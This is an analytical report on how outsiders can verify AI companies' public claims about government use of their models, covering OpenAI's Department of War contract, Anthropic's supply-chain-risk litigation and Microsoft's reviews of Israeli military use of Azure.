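# Verifying AI companies' public claims about what government customers do with their services

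## What do AI companies say about government use, and what would verify it?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence to governments often tell the public what those customers do with it, or cannot do with it. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons come up most. Usually the company has a usage policy, its written rules for customers, and then assures the public in a blog post or interview that a particular government will follow them. Outsiders can seldom check these claims, because the use happens inside an agency, often on a classified network, and most of the paperwork stays there too. Governments and campaigners have faced the same problem with minerals, clothing, arms and spyware, and have tried disclosure laws, audits and inspections of the buyer, with mixed results.

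On 28 February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made an unusually detailed claim of this kind. The day before, it had agreed to supply its models to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, or Pentagon) for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines, or uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI said it was confident because the models would run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" it controls (the refusals, filters and monitoring around a model), engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, and the contract would bind the Department. Asked whether the deal would let the Department conduct mass surveillance of Americans, the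 company answered no, "we are confident that this cannot happen". On 2 March, after criticism, it added a new surveillance clause and reported an assurance from the Department that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use the service.

OpenAI also wrote that its set-up would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or outputs into allowed and suspect. "Independently" can only mean independently of the Department, because OpenAI would be checking its own claim about a paying customer. OpenAI said it would be able to check, but did not commit to checking at set intervals or to telling anyone what it found.

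### What the published clauses leave open

The contract language OpenAI published first allows the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The later clauses restrict that use much less than the red lines would.

The gap between the red line and the contract is clearest for weapons. The red line bars any use to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract bars using the system to "independently direct" them only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where nothing requires human control, the clause has no effect, and the Department writes its own policy. The directive that the contract cites, number 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify what level is appropriate. The word "independently" narrows the clause further, because a model that proposes targets for an officer to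 approve does not direct weapons independently, however quick the approval. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) cites the Israeli system Lavender, whose human reviewers spent less than a minute on each target the software generated.

OpenAI has a reply that does not depend on the clause. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model to run at the "edge", on a computer in or near the weapon, and that this contract covers only the cloud. This is a better claim because someone could inspect where the model runs. But it holds only if no weapon takes instructions from a distant data centre over a network, and it doesn't cover earlier work, such as drawing up target lists.

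The clause on high-stakes decisions is close to circular. It only bars the Department from automating decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities".

The February clause on surveillance ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (roughly, citizens and permanent residents), so monitoring under almost any constraint would fall outside it. The March clause is stronger because it covers domestic surveillance generally, mass or not, and explicitly mentions personal data bought from commercial brokers. But it bars the Department only from "intentionally" using the system for such surveillance, and it describes the barred conduct as "deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring.

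Those two words may matter a great deal. Laperruque, a privacy specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that when agencies collect Americans' data under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order governing intelligence work, they generally treat the collection as incidental to another aim. His example is the US Special Operations Command, which bought location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one user in a hundred were American, the military would hold location data on nearly a million Americans, and arguably would have tracked none of them deliberately.

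The word "surveillance" is also ambiguous. The government has long maintained that it means collecting data, not searching data the government already holds. On that view, an analyst who used a model to sort purchased records and profile a website's visitors might not be conducting surveillance. But the clause refers to the "use" of commercial data, which suggests that such analysis would count. Laperruque finds no published definition that would settle the question.

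OpenAI summarised the March clause as making explicit that its tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The summary omits the word "intentionally" from the clause, so a reader would understand a broader promise than the one the Department signed.

All these clauses depend on existing law, which the government could change. OpenAI's reply to that worry was that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". In the excerpts it has published, however, only the weapons directive is cited with the date of a particular version. The "1978" in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is part of the statute's name, and Congress has amended that act many times. An unpublished clause may fix the versions of the other laws. Even then, the laws would have to be interpreted, and Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published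 its reasons for thinking that buying Americans' data in bulk complies with the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. No independent court has ruled on the practice either. Whether a use was "lawful", and so whether OpenAI's claim about it was true, could therefore depend on a memo that nobody outside government is allowed to read.

The exclusion of the intelligence agencies looks like the easiest part of the statement to check, because it concerns named organisations and has a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI says the Department "affirmed" this exclusion, but it does not appear in the clauses OpenAI printed. Laperruque asks what happens when NSA staff sit on a joint task force or ask another part of the Department to run a job for them.

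The words "all lawful purposes" were already at the centre of a dispute between the Department and Anthropic, maker of the Claude models. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a status Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Some accounts therefore date the designation to February, but the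 formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that designation unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had also broken the statute. The government had already appealed her preliminary injunction in April, and that appeal was on hold during a parallel case in Washington over a second designation, made under a broader 2018 procurement law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still open on 20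 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

Other AI companies have since signed deals that "appear to" give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Their public statements about those deals deserve the same close reading.

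### Five kinds of claim

A company that tells the public "the government does not use our AI for that" may mean that a rule prohibits the use, that the contract contains the rule, that a technical barrier enforces it, that the company looked for violations and found none, or that the use did not happen. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and different people hold that evidence.

| Claim | Instance in the statement by OpenAI | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
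|---|---|---|---|
| A rule exists | The three red lines | The published policy, with its date and past versions | Anyone |
| The contract contains it | The printed clauses | The whole signed contract, with definitions and amendments | The provider and the agency; an integrator, if the sale went through one |
| A technical barrier enforces it | Cloud-only deployment; the safety stack | The configuration actually running, and tests that try to get past it | The provider and the cloud host |
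| We looked and found no breach | None yet, only the promise to verify | Which records, which period, who searched, what would have counted as a breach | Whoever searched; the agency, for everything out of the searcher's reach |
| The use did not happen | "Our tools will not be used" for domestic surveillance | A full record of what the customer did, including what it did with the outputs | The agency; integrators in part; people affected, for single cases |

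An integrator is a contractor that builds another company's model into its own product and sells that product to the government. Integrators complicate the contract row because the agency may have signed a contract with the integrator and not with the AI company. In either case, a company that publishes excerpts chooses which parts to show, and an omitted definition can cancel the effect of a published clause. Outsiders can sometimes get the original contracts through requests under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

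None of these claims implies the next. Anthropic's two limits were in the usage policy that the Department's platform partners had accepted, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy was "purely contractual" and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and no direct view of how the Department used the model. A barrier on one product also doesn't prove that another product has one. The court found that safeguards on the commercial version of Claude could intervene when they detected harmful activity, but the monitoring on the version for national security customers could not.

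Since the September ruling, an AI company in the United States that advertises a strong barrier to the public may be describing a risk to its government customer. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the opinion on the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the Department had justified the designation by citing Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who may manipulate a product to deny the government a function, whatever the motive. OpenAI had told the public that it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack and would be "running and updating classifiers". If it does have that control, its power seems similar to the one that counted against Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement"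 of its restrictions. It is also possible that OpenAI's barrier does little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called it "safety theater" in a memo to staff. He is a rival and wrote the memo on the day Anthropic lost the government's business, but nobody outside the deal can test his claim from what OpenAI has published.

A company's report that it found no breach is only as reliable as its search for one. A company that cannot see its customer's activity can only ask about it, and asking carries risks. One of the Department's grounds for designating Anthropic was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports in the record, the contractor was Palantir, which builds AI models into software for the military, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil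 Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk memo, took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Judge Lin noted that the record did not show what the executive's concern was, and that Amodei had told the Department, before it acted, that the company had no objection. Suppliers who know this history might still hesitate to ask a contractor what happened.

The claim that a use did not happen is the one the public cares about most and the hardest to support. One documented case refutes it, but confirming it would take the agency's complete record. The people affected are the most likely source of a counterexample, but they seldom know which software was involved. Someone whom border officers stop and question sees the officers, but not the software that picked out the name or the company that supplied it. When OpenAI answered "no" on mass surveillance,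 it cited its safety stack, its contract and existing law. These are grounds for the contract and barrier claims, but OpenAI used them to support a prediction that the use would not happen.

### Four tests

Four tests will serve for judging any of these claims.

A claim must be precise enough that some event could prove it false, and one way to check this is to ask the company to name such an event. The promise about the NSA passes this test, because an NSA analyst logging in would break it. OpenAI did not define "mass domestic surveillance", so the company and its critics could agree on every fact about a programme and still disagree about whether the term applied.

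Verifying a claim about government use requires evidence of that use. If nobody recorded the requests, or the system deleted them after thirty days, even an honest inquiry cannot recover them later. Whether the records exist depends on choices made when the system was built, long before anybody has a reason to look.

Someone independent of both the seller and the buyer must have access to that evidence. OpenAI's cleared engineers may see a good deal, but OpenAI pays them, and the secrecy rules of their clearances limit what they could tell anyone. The Department's own inspectors have better access, but they work for the institution whose conduct is in doubt.

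A false claim must also have consequences for whoever made it. When asked what would happen if the government broke the terms, OpenAI said it could end the contract and added, "We don't expect that to happen." Ending the contract would penalize the Department and be expensive for OpenAI. It would not address a misleading statement to the public, and OpenAI would have strong commercial reasons to leave such a statement uncorrected.

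A claim has to pass all four. Precise wording and excellent logs achieve little if only the customer may read the logs.

### The vocabulary of checking

People in this field use several words for checking as though they were interchangeable, and companies gain by the confusion.

A disclosure law requires a company to publish information but not to change its conduct. Unless the law also requires someone to check that information, readers get only the company's own account. OpenAI's published clauses are a voluntary disclosure.

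Due diligence is work that a company does on itself and its business partners. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) describe human rights due diligence as a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people that is linked to its business. For a seller of AI, much of that harm comes from what customers do with the product, so due diligence would mean asking an agency before the sale what it intends to do and checking afterwards what it did. Outsiders learn what the company finds only through disclosure.

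An audit examines evidence against fixed criteria, so its findings depend on the criteria as much as on the examiner. If OpenAI asked an auditor to check compliance with the March clause, the auditor would look for intentional surveillance and could report full compliance without considering the prayer-app case.

Assurance is an opinion that an independent practitioner, often an accountant, gives on someone else's claim. International standards define two levels. For reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary audit of annual accounts, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is fair in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less, mostly interviewing people and comparing figures, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. That conclusion can sound reassuring even when the practitioner has checked very little.

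Attestation has two unrelated meanings. In accountancy, it is a practitioner's signed report on another party's claim, much the same as assurance. In computer security, remote attestation means that a chip measures the software loaded on a machine and signs the result with a key that stays inside the chip, so someone elsewhere can compare it with the measurement they expect. An auditor's attestation could cover whether OpenAI's staff reviewed the requests its classifiers flagged, if the auditor had the right clearance and access to the building. Remote attestation could show, with no auditor present, that the agreed classifier was loaded on the government's server, but not what a government analyst wanted the answers for.

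## What did Microsoft's reviews of Israeli military use establish?

Outsiders rarely learn what misuse a company has overlooked, but in Microsoft's case they did. Between May 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft twice examined how the Israeli military used its AI services and its cloud platform, Azure. In May 2025 it reported that it had found no evidence of misuse. After journalists described one military unit's use in detail, Microsoft found enough evidence in its own records to cut off some of the unit's services.

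Microsoft (2025) published its May statement after employees protested and the press reported on its work for the Israel Ministry of Defense. Microsoft's own reviewers and an outside firm had interviewed "dozens of employees" and read documents. They had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The second finding was broader because the terms also prohibit mass surveillance.

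Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it wrote. It ended by saying it believed it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had approached Microsoft in 2021 because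 the army's servers could not hold so much material, and Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area within Azure for the unit. Three intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. +972 Magazine calculated that this was equivalent in size to roughly 200 million hours of audio, but added that nobody could tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* (2025), a briefing for shareholders from the campaign group Ekō and allied investor organisations, presented the size comparison as a count of Palestinian phone recordings.

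Microsoft replied that it had never known of any such surveillance and that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. The army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. Seven weeks later Microsoft reported evidence that the ministry had used Azure storage, so a reviewer who had only asked the customer would have got a misleading answer.

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm, and promised to publish the factual findings. Globes reported in *Microsoft president* that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said later that month that the responsible step was to "get to the truth of how our services are being used". On 25 September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for a unit within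 the ministry. The reviewers had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. He thanked the Guardian, saying that some of its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

The matter closed in early June 2026 with Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which The National covered in *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Covington had finished, and its factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft confirmed that the ministry had used storage in the place the reporters named, and it acted on that. Neither Smith's memo nor the summary states that the unit broke the terms of service or that recordings of civilians were on the servers. Critics have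 sometimes overstated what Microsoft admitted. For example, IPJC (2026), a faith-based investor group, wrote in its shareholder proposal that Microsoft had "confirmed" the storage of mass surveillance data.

### How the two reviews differed

| | May 2025 review | Covington review |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| What prompted it | Employee protests and press reports about the war in Gaza | The Guardian's article of 6 August 2025 |
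| Who did the work | Microsoft, and an outside law firm it has not named | Covington & Burling, and a consulting firm it has not named |
| What the reviewers asked | Had anyone used Azure or AI to harm people in Gaza? Had the ministry broken the terms? | Had a military unit stored calls from mass surveillance on Azure? |
| What they used | Interviews with dozens of employees; documents | Financial statements, internal documents, email and messages |
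| What they did not open | Customer content; customers' own servers; other providers' clouds | Customer content |
| What they reported | No evidence of harm or of a breach | Evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting |

Microsoft's privacy rule cannot explain why the May reviewers missed the storage, because Covington worked under the same rule and found evidence in Microsoft's business records. Microsoft would have had billing and usage figures for the Dutch storage in May. It also had the internal documents that later leaked, one of which described the contact between its engineers and Unit 8200 as "daily". *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* points out that this undercuts Smith's explanation. The Guardian had sources in Israeli intelligence whom Microsoft could not have questioned, but part of its evidence came from Microsoft's own documents.

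The more likely explanation is that in August the reviewers knew what to look for. Reporters had named a unit, a country and a type of file, while the May reviewers had a much vaguer question about harm in Gaza. Without knowing what was stored, they had little reason to connect a storage bill with surveillance, because large storage accounts are ordinary business for a cloud company and dozens of Israeli army units were customers.

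Microsoft was the only client for both reviews, so in that sense neither was independent. Microsoft calls both "attorney-directed", an arrangement that often allows a company to claim legal privilege and keep the full report private. Covington had worked for Microsoft before. In 2020 it investigated AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition firm in which Microsoft had invested, and found that the firm's technology had not been used for mass surveillance. Microsoft sold its stake anyway. Smith is also a former Covington partner. Despite these ties, Covington produced evidence in 2025 that embarrassed Microsoft, although Microsoft defined what the firm would investigate and decided how much of the result to publish.

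### Staff who answer to the customer

Intelligence agencies discuss secret work only with people they have cleared. When a foreign agency buys from an American company, those people are usually the company's local employees, and the law may forbid them to tell uncleared colleagues what they learn, so executives at headquarters may not find out what the customer is doing. Microsoft has not said that clearances kept anything from its headquarters, but in its June summary it promised to look more closely at security clearances "in relevant non-U.S. markets", which presumably include Israel.

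The Guardian also reported doubts about the loyalty of Microsoft staff in Israel. The May finding rested on their assurances, and senior executives had begun to wonder whether some of them had put the army ahead of the company, as Arab News relayed in *Microsoft investigates ties with IDF after investigation reveals mass surveillance program* (2025). The Guardian had identified several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200, and all had posted online that they were veterans or reservists of the unit. This alone is weak evidence of concealment, because Israel has conscription and many people in its technology industry once served in Unit 8200.

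The May interviews could have led Microsoft to a wrong conclusion even if nobody lied. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the project was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The executives had heard that the unit was out of storage space and that the files were audio. If an interviewer had asked one of them whether the customer had ever mentioned surveillance, the honest answer might have been no.

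In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left along with several other managers. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites a Globes report that Microsoft had been investigating whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported in June that the investigators had also asked whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties. The published summary covers neither the departures nor that question. EFF, a US digital rights group, had joined four other organisations in asking Microsoft to release its findings. It complained that "we shouldn't have to infer the connection" between the personnel change and the investigation. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, is more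 approving and says Microsoft took "firm steps" to change after discovering what its subsidiary had been doing.

### Why nobody read the files

Smith gave two principles for the investigation: Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not read customers' content "in this type of investigation". He presented privacy as a business matter as well as a right, since customers pay for a service they can trust.

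The argument has some force. A cloud company that opened a government's files because of a newspaper article could open a hospital's or a newspaper's files on the same basis. Reviewers who played the recordings would also have heard the private calls of people who had no say in being recorded.

As a result, Microsoft never established what the files were. They may also have been moved before Covington could have opened them. According to The Decoder, the Guardian later reported that the data seemed to have left the country after the August article appeared, and that sources said Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft says only that the ministry "apparently planned" a transfer to a competitor.

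Microsoft disabled the services based on the evidence it had, without reading the ministry's content. It then gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use had complied with the terms. This puts the burden of proof on the customer, the only party able to meet it. Microsoft has not reported how the ministry responded.

Shareholder critics regard the privacy rule as Microsoft's own choice. The company writes its terms of service, and it could reserve a right to inspect when it sells to an intelligence agency. But the agency could then switch to another provider. Globes reported that Israeli defence units have already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, whose contracts with the government provide for data centres inside Israel, partly to keep the data away from foreign regulators.

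Critics have a stronger case about what Microsoft has withheld. In August 2025 the company promised to share Covington's factual findings. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), issued before a shareholder vote due on 8 December, criticizes the June summary for omitting the methodology, specific findings, and whether the army used surveillance data to choose targets. The criticism about methodology is slightly overstated, because the summary does name the kind of records Covington used, but it does not say how many people Covington interviewed, whose email it searched or which years it covered. Publishing these facts about Microsoft would reveal none of the customer's content. Microsoft has also not said which elements of the Guardian's reporting its evidence supported.

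Microsoft has said even less about the rest of its business with the Israeli military. The investors count at least 635 active subscriptions, and Microsoft has not said publicly how many it disabled. Human Rights Watch, in *Palestine* (2025), called the cut-off "an important first step" and asked for a comprehensive review of the company's dealings with the Israeli authorities.

### What "we found no evidence" is worth

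The value of a clean review depends on how likely the reviewers were to find misuse if it was there. Suppose a company reviews 100 government customers, 50 of whom are misusing its service, and its reviewers catch one misuser in five and never accuse an innocent customer. They catch 10 and give the other 90 a clean review, though 40 of those are misusing the service. A clean review therefore lowers the probability that a given customer is misusing the service from 50% to about 44%.

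If *p* is the probability of misuse before the review and *d* is the chance that the review would detect it, the probability of misuse after a clean review is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 50%, a clean result lowers the probability to 33% when the review detects half of all misuse, and to 9% when it detects 90%.

The one-in-five detection rate is invented, but a real review could have one that low. If half of all misuse takes place on the customer's own servers or in another company's cloud, a review that excludes both and catches 40% of the remaining misuse will catch 20% overall. Microsoft's May review excluded both.

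In 2023 the law firm Foley Hoag assessed Microsoft's sales to US law enforcement and immigration agencies and found no direct evidence that the company's products had contributed to harm. According to *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, the assessment excluded military agencies at Microsoft's request. Its chance of detecting harm by a military customer, *d*, was therefore zero, and its result should not change anyone's estimate of whether such harm occurred. Foley Hoag recommended that Microsoft consider assessing its military business, and the investors found no public sign that the company had done so before the Gaza allegations.

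Three clean reviews of the same customer, each with a one-in-five chance of detecting misuse, would lower a 50% probability of misuse only to 34%, and that assumes the reviews are independent. If all three teams interview the same employees in the same office, the later reviews add very little.

The Unit 8200 case also gives a rough idea of how good the May review was. If the journalists' account is right, the reviewers missed a very large project. Reviewers who catch one case in five will miss a given case 80% of the time, while reviewers who catch nine in ten will miss it 10% of the time, so a miss is eight times as likely from the poorer reviewers. That ratio probably overstates the evidence against the review, since the case is famous because a review missed it, and customers whom Microsoft rightly cleared get little coverage. One half may also be the wrong starting probability of misuse.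 It is surely too high for most government customers, and perhaps too low for a signals intelligence unit that has run out of storage for audio files.

### The five follow-up measures

After the factual review, Covington suggested changes to Microsoft's procedures. Microsoft combined them with ideas of its own and announced five measures:

1. Better human rights checks before it signs national security contracts.
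2. A review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Periodic reviews of its acceptable-use and national security policies as circumstances change, with new triggers for extra due diligence and clearer routes for passing a concern upwards.
4. More guidance for employees on what the policies mean in practice.
5. More ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous channel called "Trusted Technology Review".

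Smith had already announced two of these, the reporting channel and the work on pre-contract checks, in a staff email of 5 November 2025 included in Microsoft's *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025). The clearer routes for concerns address a weakness Foley Hoag described in 2023, when it found that Microsoft had few internal procedures for identifying human rights risks and passing them on. Microsoft gave almost no dates, and it did not promise to check regularly how existing customers use its services or to publish the results of such checks.

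These measures probably would not have caught the Unit 8200 project. A pre-contract check depends on how the sales team describes the deal, and as late as August 2025 Microsoft was describing its work with the unit as cybersecurity. The clearance review comes closest to addressing the reported cause. But Microsoft also says it will keep obeying every country's clearance laws, and better training will not help if such a law forbids an employee from sharing information with headquarters.

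Microsoft's firing of protesters may discourage other employees from using the reporting channel. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says that employees had been raising these risks since 2024, and that in 2025 Microsoft fired four who had taken part in protests. Some of the protesters had forced their way into Smith's office, so Microsoft may not have fired the four for what they said. The protesters could mostly only repeat what they had read in the press. The most useful report would have come from someone in Israel who knew what the storage held, but that person might have broken the law by sending it.

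## How much can an AI company see of what a government does with its models?

Microsoft ran the data centres that the Israeli military was using, so it could search bills and internal messages in its second review. The maker of an AI model often has less evidence, because its model may run on another firm's servers, inside another firm's software, or on a network that it can't connect to. In those cases, other people hold most of the records.

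In the table below, "provider" means the company that made the model. Few government contracts are public and their terms vary, so a particular deal may differ from what the table shows.

| Where the model runs | Who holds prompts and outputs | Who holds account and billing records | Who runs the classifiers | Who can switch it off | What the provider learns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
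| The provider's own cloud | The provider, for as long as it keeps them | The provider | The provider | The provider | Most of what the customer typed, unless it has promised not to look |
| Another company's government cloud | The cloud company or the agency | The cloud company | Either company, depending on the contract | The cloud company; the provider only if the contract allows | Sales totals, and whatever the cloud company passes on |
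| An integrator's product | The integrator and the agency | The integrator | The integrator or the cloud host | The integrator, the host or the agency | Sales totals, and whatever the integrator passes on |
| A classified or air-gapped network | The agency and its contractors | The agency and its contractors | Usually the agency's side; OpenAI says it will run its own | The agency | Whatever feedback the agency gives |
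| Weights on the customer's own machines | The customer | Nobody, if the download was free | The customer, if anyone | The customer | Nothing, unless somebody tells it |

A deployment can fall into several rows at once. In early 2026, for example, the US military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks, in Amazon's cloud and inside a Palantir product. The provider then sees only what the most restrictive arrangement allows.

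### From the provider's cloud to the customer's machines

A provider can see nearly everything that happens on its own service. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* for consumers lists account details, payment information, and the text, files and images that people submit, along with Claude's answers. Anthropic therefore has a fuller record of how consumers use Claude than of how a military command uses it to plan an air campaign.

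A provider can also learn about a government customer's work when its safeguards refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to fix the problem once it became aware of it. When customers complain about refusals, the provider learns something about their work. A version tailored to national security users refuses less, so the provider learns less this way.

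When an agency buys a model through a cloud company, the cloud company has the account and bills the agency. Poulson wrote in *Your AI is Your Rifle* that OpenAI and Microsoft gave conflicting accounts of whether the US military was using OpenAI's models, which Microsoft sold to government through its Azure cloud. He thought the arrangement gave OpenAI "plausible deniability". OpenAI may not have known whether the military was using its models, but it had agreed to sell them in a way that made it likely not to know.

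An integrator adds another layer between the AI company and the government's use of its models. The best-known case is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command platform that, according to the Brennan Center, has been used in Iran, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen. Toh and Mullins explain that taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. It combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web with AI tools from several companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Maven uses Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them.

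An officer using such a platform works in Palantir's interface. The software may split the officer's request into pieces and send each to a different model, so Claude might be asked to summarise a paragraph that no officer wrote. Only Palantir and the military could then connect the officer's question to the model that handled it and to a strike. Anthropic could ask Palantir, but the one time it is known to have asked a contractor about an operation, the Department of War later included the question among its grounds for blacklisting Anthropic.

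Tracing an output to one company's model will probably get harder. An analysis from Fudan University, citing the trade publication Breaking Defense, reports that by May 2026 the Department had authorised eight firms to work in its classified environments, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. If a platform can switch between models from week to week, a provider may not know whether its model was running on a given day.

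The best evidence about classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic's role ends when it delivers the model to the Department or a main contractor. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot send out a fix as an ordinary software company would, because changing the model means training a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers then test. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that any update needs the approval of the government and its cloud provider. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) identifies that provider as Amazon Web Services. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court in Washington it had no "kill switch".

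Anthropic had a strong motive to say it can't see or touch the model the government uses, because the Department was accusing it of being able to sabotage military operations. But the government had just as strong a motive to prove Anthropic wrong, and it gave up trying. On 17 March Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the point and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". Anthropic's claim is therefore about as well supported as any fact in this field.

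Companies benefit from claiming to see a lot when they are reassuring the public and very little when they are answering an accusation. OpenAI was reassuring the public when it made claims about its classified work, and no opponent has yet tested those claims in court. They could still be true, because a classified network hides a customer's activity from the provider only if the customer lets no information out, and OpenAI may have negotiated terms that let some out.

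Anyone, including a government, can download an open-weight model and run it without involving the provider. *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, by Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in June 2025, discusses a February 2026 Bloomberg report that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's open models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that this use would have to comply with the company's usage policy, but OpenAI has no way to check through the model whether the people running the trial complied.

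### Claude in the war with Iran

The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that the United States used Claude in a major air attack on Iran that began within hours of President Trump's 27 February ban on Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter told the paper that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Central Command declined to say which systems it was using. Olson's Bloomberg column *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), published days later, described the same three uses but cited the Journal, so it is not an independent source.

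Trump's order gave the Department six months to phase Claude out, and Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to that long. Many accounts nevertheless present its use during this period as defiance of the ban. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, for example, says Central Command used Claude "despite Hegseth's ban".

The phase-out showed that the government controls when a model is removed from its systems. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The military found it much harder, and in October Toh and Mullins were still citing reports that it was struggling to get Claude out of critical systems. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract, but on a network like the one Claude was running on, that would not by itself stop the model.

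On 28 February, the first day of the strikes, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian town of Minab. Amnesty International reported more than 150 dead, at least 120 of them children. Its investigation and several others concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen" and that he didn't know what part Claude had played. The Next Web's 10 June report on the interview quotes him as saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used".

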